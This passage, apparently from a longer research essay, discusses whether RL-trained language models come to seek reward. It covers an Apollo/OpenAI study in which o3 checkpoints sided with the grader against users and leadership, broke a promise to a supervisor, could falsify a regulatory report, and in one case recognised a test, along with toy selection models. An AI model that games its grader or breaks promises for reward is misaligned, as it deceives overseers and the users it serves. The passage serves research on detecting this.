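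Turner later added that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't use a model of the world to plan. This matters for one of the main replies, in which the writer gwern argued that reward is in fact the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*. AlphaZero, for example, searches future positions for moves that lead to a win, which is what its training rewards. Step 1 doesn't describe programs like AlphaZero, because they use their estimates of future reward to choose each move.

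Steps 3 and 4 are harder to defend for language models, even those trained with policy gradients. Unlike a maze network, which has no concept of a grader, a language model has learned about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning from text before it receives its first reward. Its reasoning can therefore refer to them, and training can strengthen that reasoning. Developers also train it on so many kinds of task that habits suited to one may earn little reward on the next.

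In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, training selects among ways of thinking. How common each becomes depends on how much reward its behaviour earns and how likely it was to begin with. In the essay's example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from a reward model. An agent could aim at the reward, at passing the tests or at a high score, and earn about the same reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* accordingly treats reward-seeking as one of a family of aims that do equally well in training, with no special reason to expect it to emerge over the others.

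Which goal the agent learns would affect how dangerous it is. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes a reward-seeker as caring only about the reward for its current actions, so separate copies have no common goal to work towards. That makes such agents easier to defend against than ones that secretly pursue a long-term plan, though Redwood still expects vastly superhuman reward-seekers to be extremely dangerous.

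### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran the kind of test needed for the right-hand column of the cup table. They changed what a language model believed about its grader, the automatic process that scores its work in training, and measured how much its behaviour changed to match.

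The researchers trained each new belief into the model using about 4,600 invented documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, because the model could then have copied the response. The researchers couldn't rely on stating the belief in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve it, or may recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5 did the latter and wrote its code in the users' preferred style.

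Their first attempts changed beliefs about one party at a time, and failed. A model that learns that the grader rewards a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model on opposite stories. For one copy, the grader rewards double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones. For the other, it is the reverse. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

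gap = logit R(first copy) − logit R(second copy), where logit R = log(R/(1 − R))

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader. If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the gap is 1.39 + 1.39 = 2.8. The logarithms keep the measure sensitive even when a model already uses one style almost all the time.

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method always identified whom each version had been trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The original model had already favoured the grader, and the researchers think the extra training had not fully overcome this.

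They then tested four checkpoints from different stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, whether the conflict was with users, the leadership or an invented European law. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, the balance between the two sides changed comparatively little. The shift toward the grader was clear on some sets of tasks and doubtful on others.

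Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers repeated the test with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
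| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion therefore did not make it less honest, but learning that it rewards honesty made the model keep its promise. We would expect this if the model had already assumed that the grader rewards completion. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave similar results.

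The behaviour in the right-hand column nearly fits Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. The late checkpoint usually gave up the task there, against the leadership's wishes, apparently because it believed that the grader would reward this. But keeping a promise is also ordinary good behaviour, so a model might need little encouragement to do it. A test in which the grader rewards something pointless would give clearer evidence. Højmark and colleagues quote one such case, in which a user asked for an odd number, a block of data indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and a late checkpoint chose to satisfy the grader. They picked that example by hand, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

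The study also doesn't establish why the model follows the grader. Approval might be its final goal or a means to another goal, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking. The results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which is a different model from these checkpoints.

Models' internal representations also provide some evidence. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easier to cheat on differently from those that are harder to cheat on. Pushing the model's activity away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. As with the Sokoban network, the drop in reward is most informative if a random push of the same size lowers reward less.

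It is unclear how general the trend is. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this result doesn't refute the original one, but it is evidence against the idea that any reinforcement learning with an automatic grader makes a language model seek reward.

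### Why variety might favour reward-seeking

In CoinRun, more varied training fixed the problem, because going right no longer reliably earned reward once the coin could be elsewhere. Variety doesn't fix reward-seeking in the same way, because an agent that correctly works out what the grader rewards will score well wherever the coin is.

More variety might even make things worse, since *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Most arguments about how training changes a model's traits have been qualitative. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test these arguments.

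The basic mathematics of selection shows how variety could favour reward-seeking. *The Hive Mind is a Single Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2024) derives a standard equation for a large population whose members copy one another's successful choices:

rate of change of πₐ = πₐ(qₐ − v)

Here πₐ is the share of the population using strategy a, qₐ is that strategy's average reward and v is the average over all strategies. A strategy with a share of 0.1 and a reward of 0.8, in a population that averages 0.5, grows at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. If we divide both sides by πₐ and subtract the same equation for another strategy b, v drops out:

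rate of change of log(πₐ/πᵦ) = qₐ − qᵦ

So the odds between two strategies grow exponentially, at a rate set by the difference in their rewards.

We can apply this to a single agent by treating the shares as the probabilities that it uses each strategy. Suppose it begins by fumbling, which earns nothing. In each environment it could instead use a habit that works only there, or it could work out what the grader rewards and do that. Both earn enough to double their odds against fumbling in each round of practice. The habit starts at odds of 1 to 100 and reward-seeking at 1 to 1,000,000, but practice at reward-seeking carries over to every environment. With 20 rounds in total, the final odds against fumbling are:

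| Environments | Rounds in each | Local habit | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10,486 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.2 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.32 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.04 | 1.05 |

With more varied training, reward-seeking overtakes the habits only because each habit gets less practice. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in its own toy model, where reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate if the training was diverse enough.

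But the same calculation applies to any strategy that carries over, including "do what the speaker wants". If it and reward-seeking earn the same reward, variety helps both equally, and the one that started out more likely stays ahead. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* makes the related point that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries at the start. Demonstrations could therefore matter a great deal. An agent that first copied people who were trying to help might start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of helping over reward-seeking.

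Helping keeps that lead only while it earns the same reward as reward-seeking. Suppose the judge makes occasional mistakes that a reward-seeker exploits, so that the odds of reward-seeking against fumbling double each round, while the odds of helping against fumbling grow by a factor of 1.9. Helping's lead over reward-seeking then shrinks from 100 to 1 to about 36 to 1 after 20 rounds, and is gone after 90.
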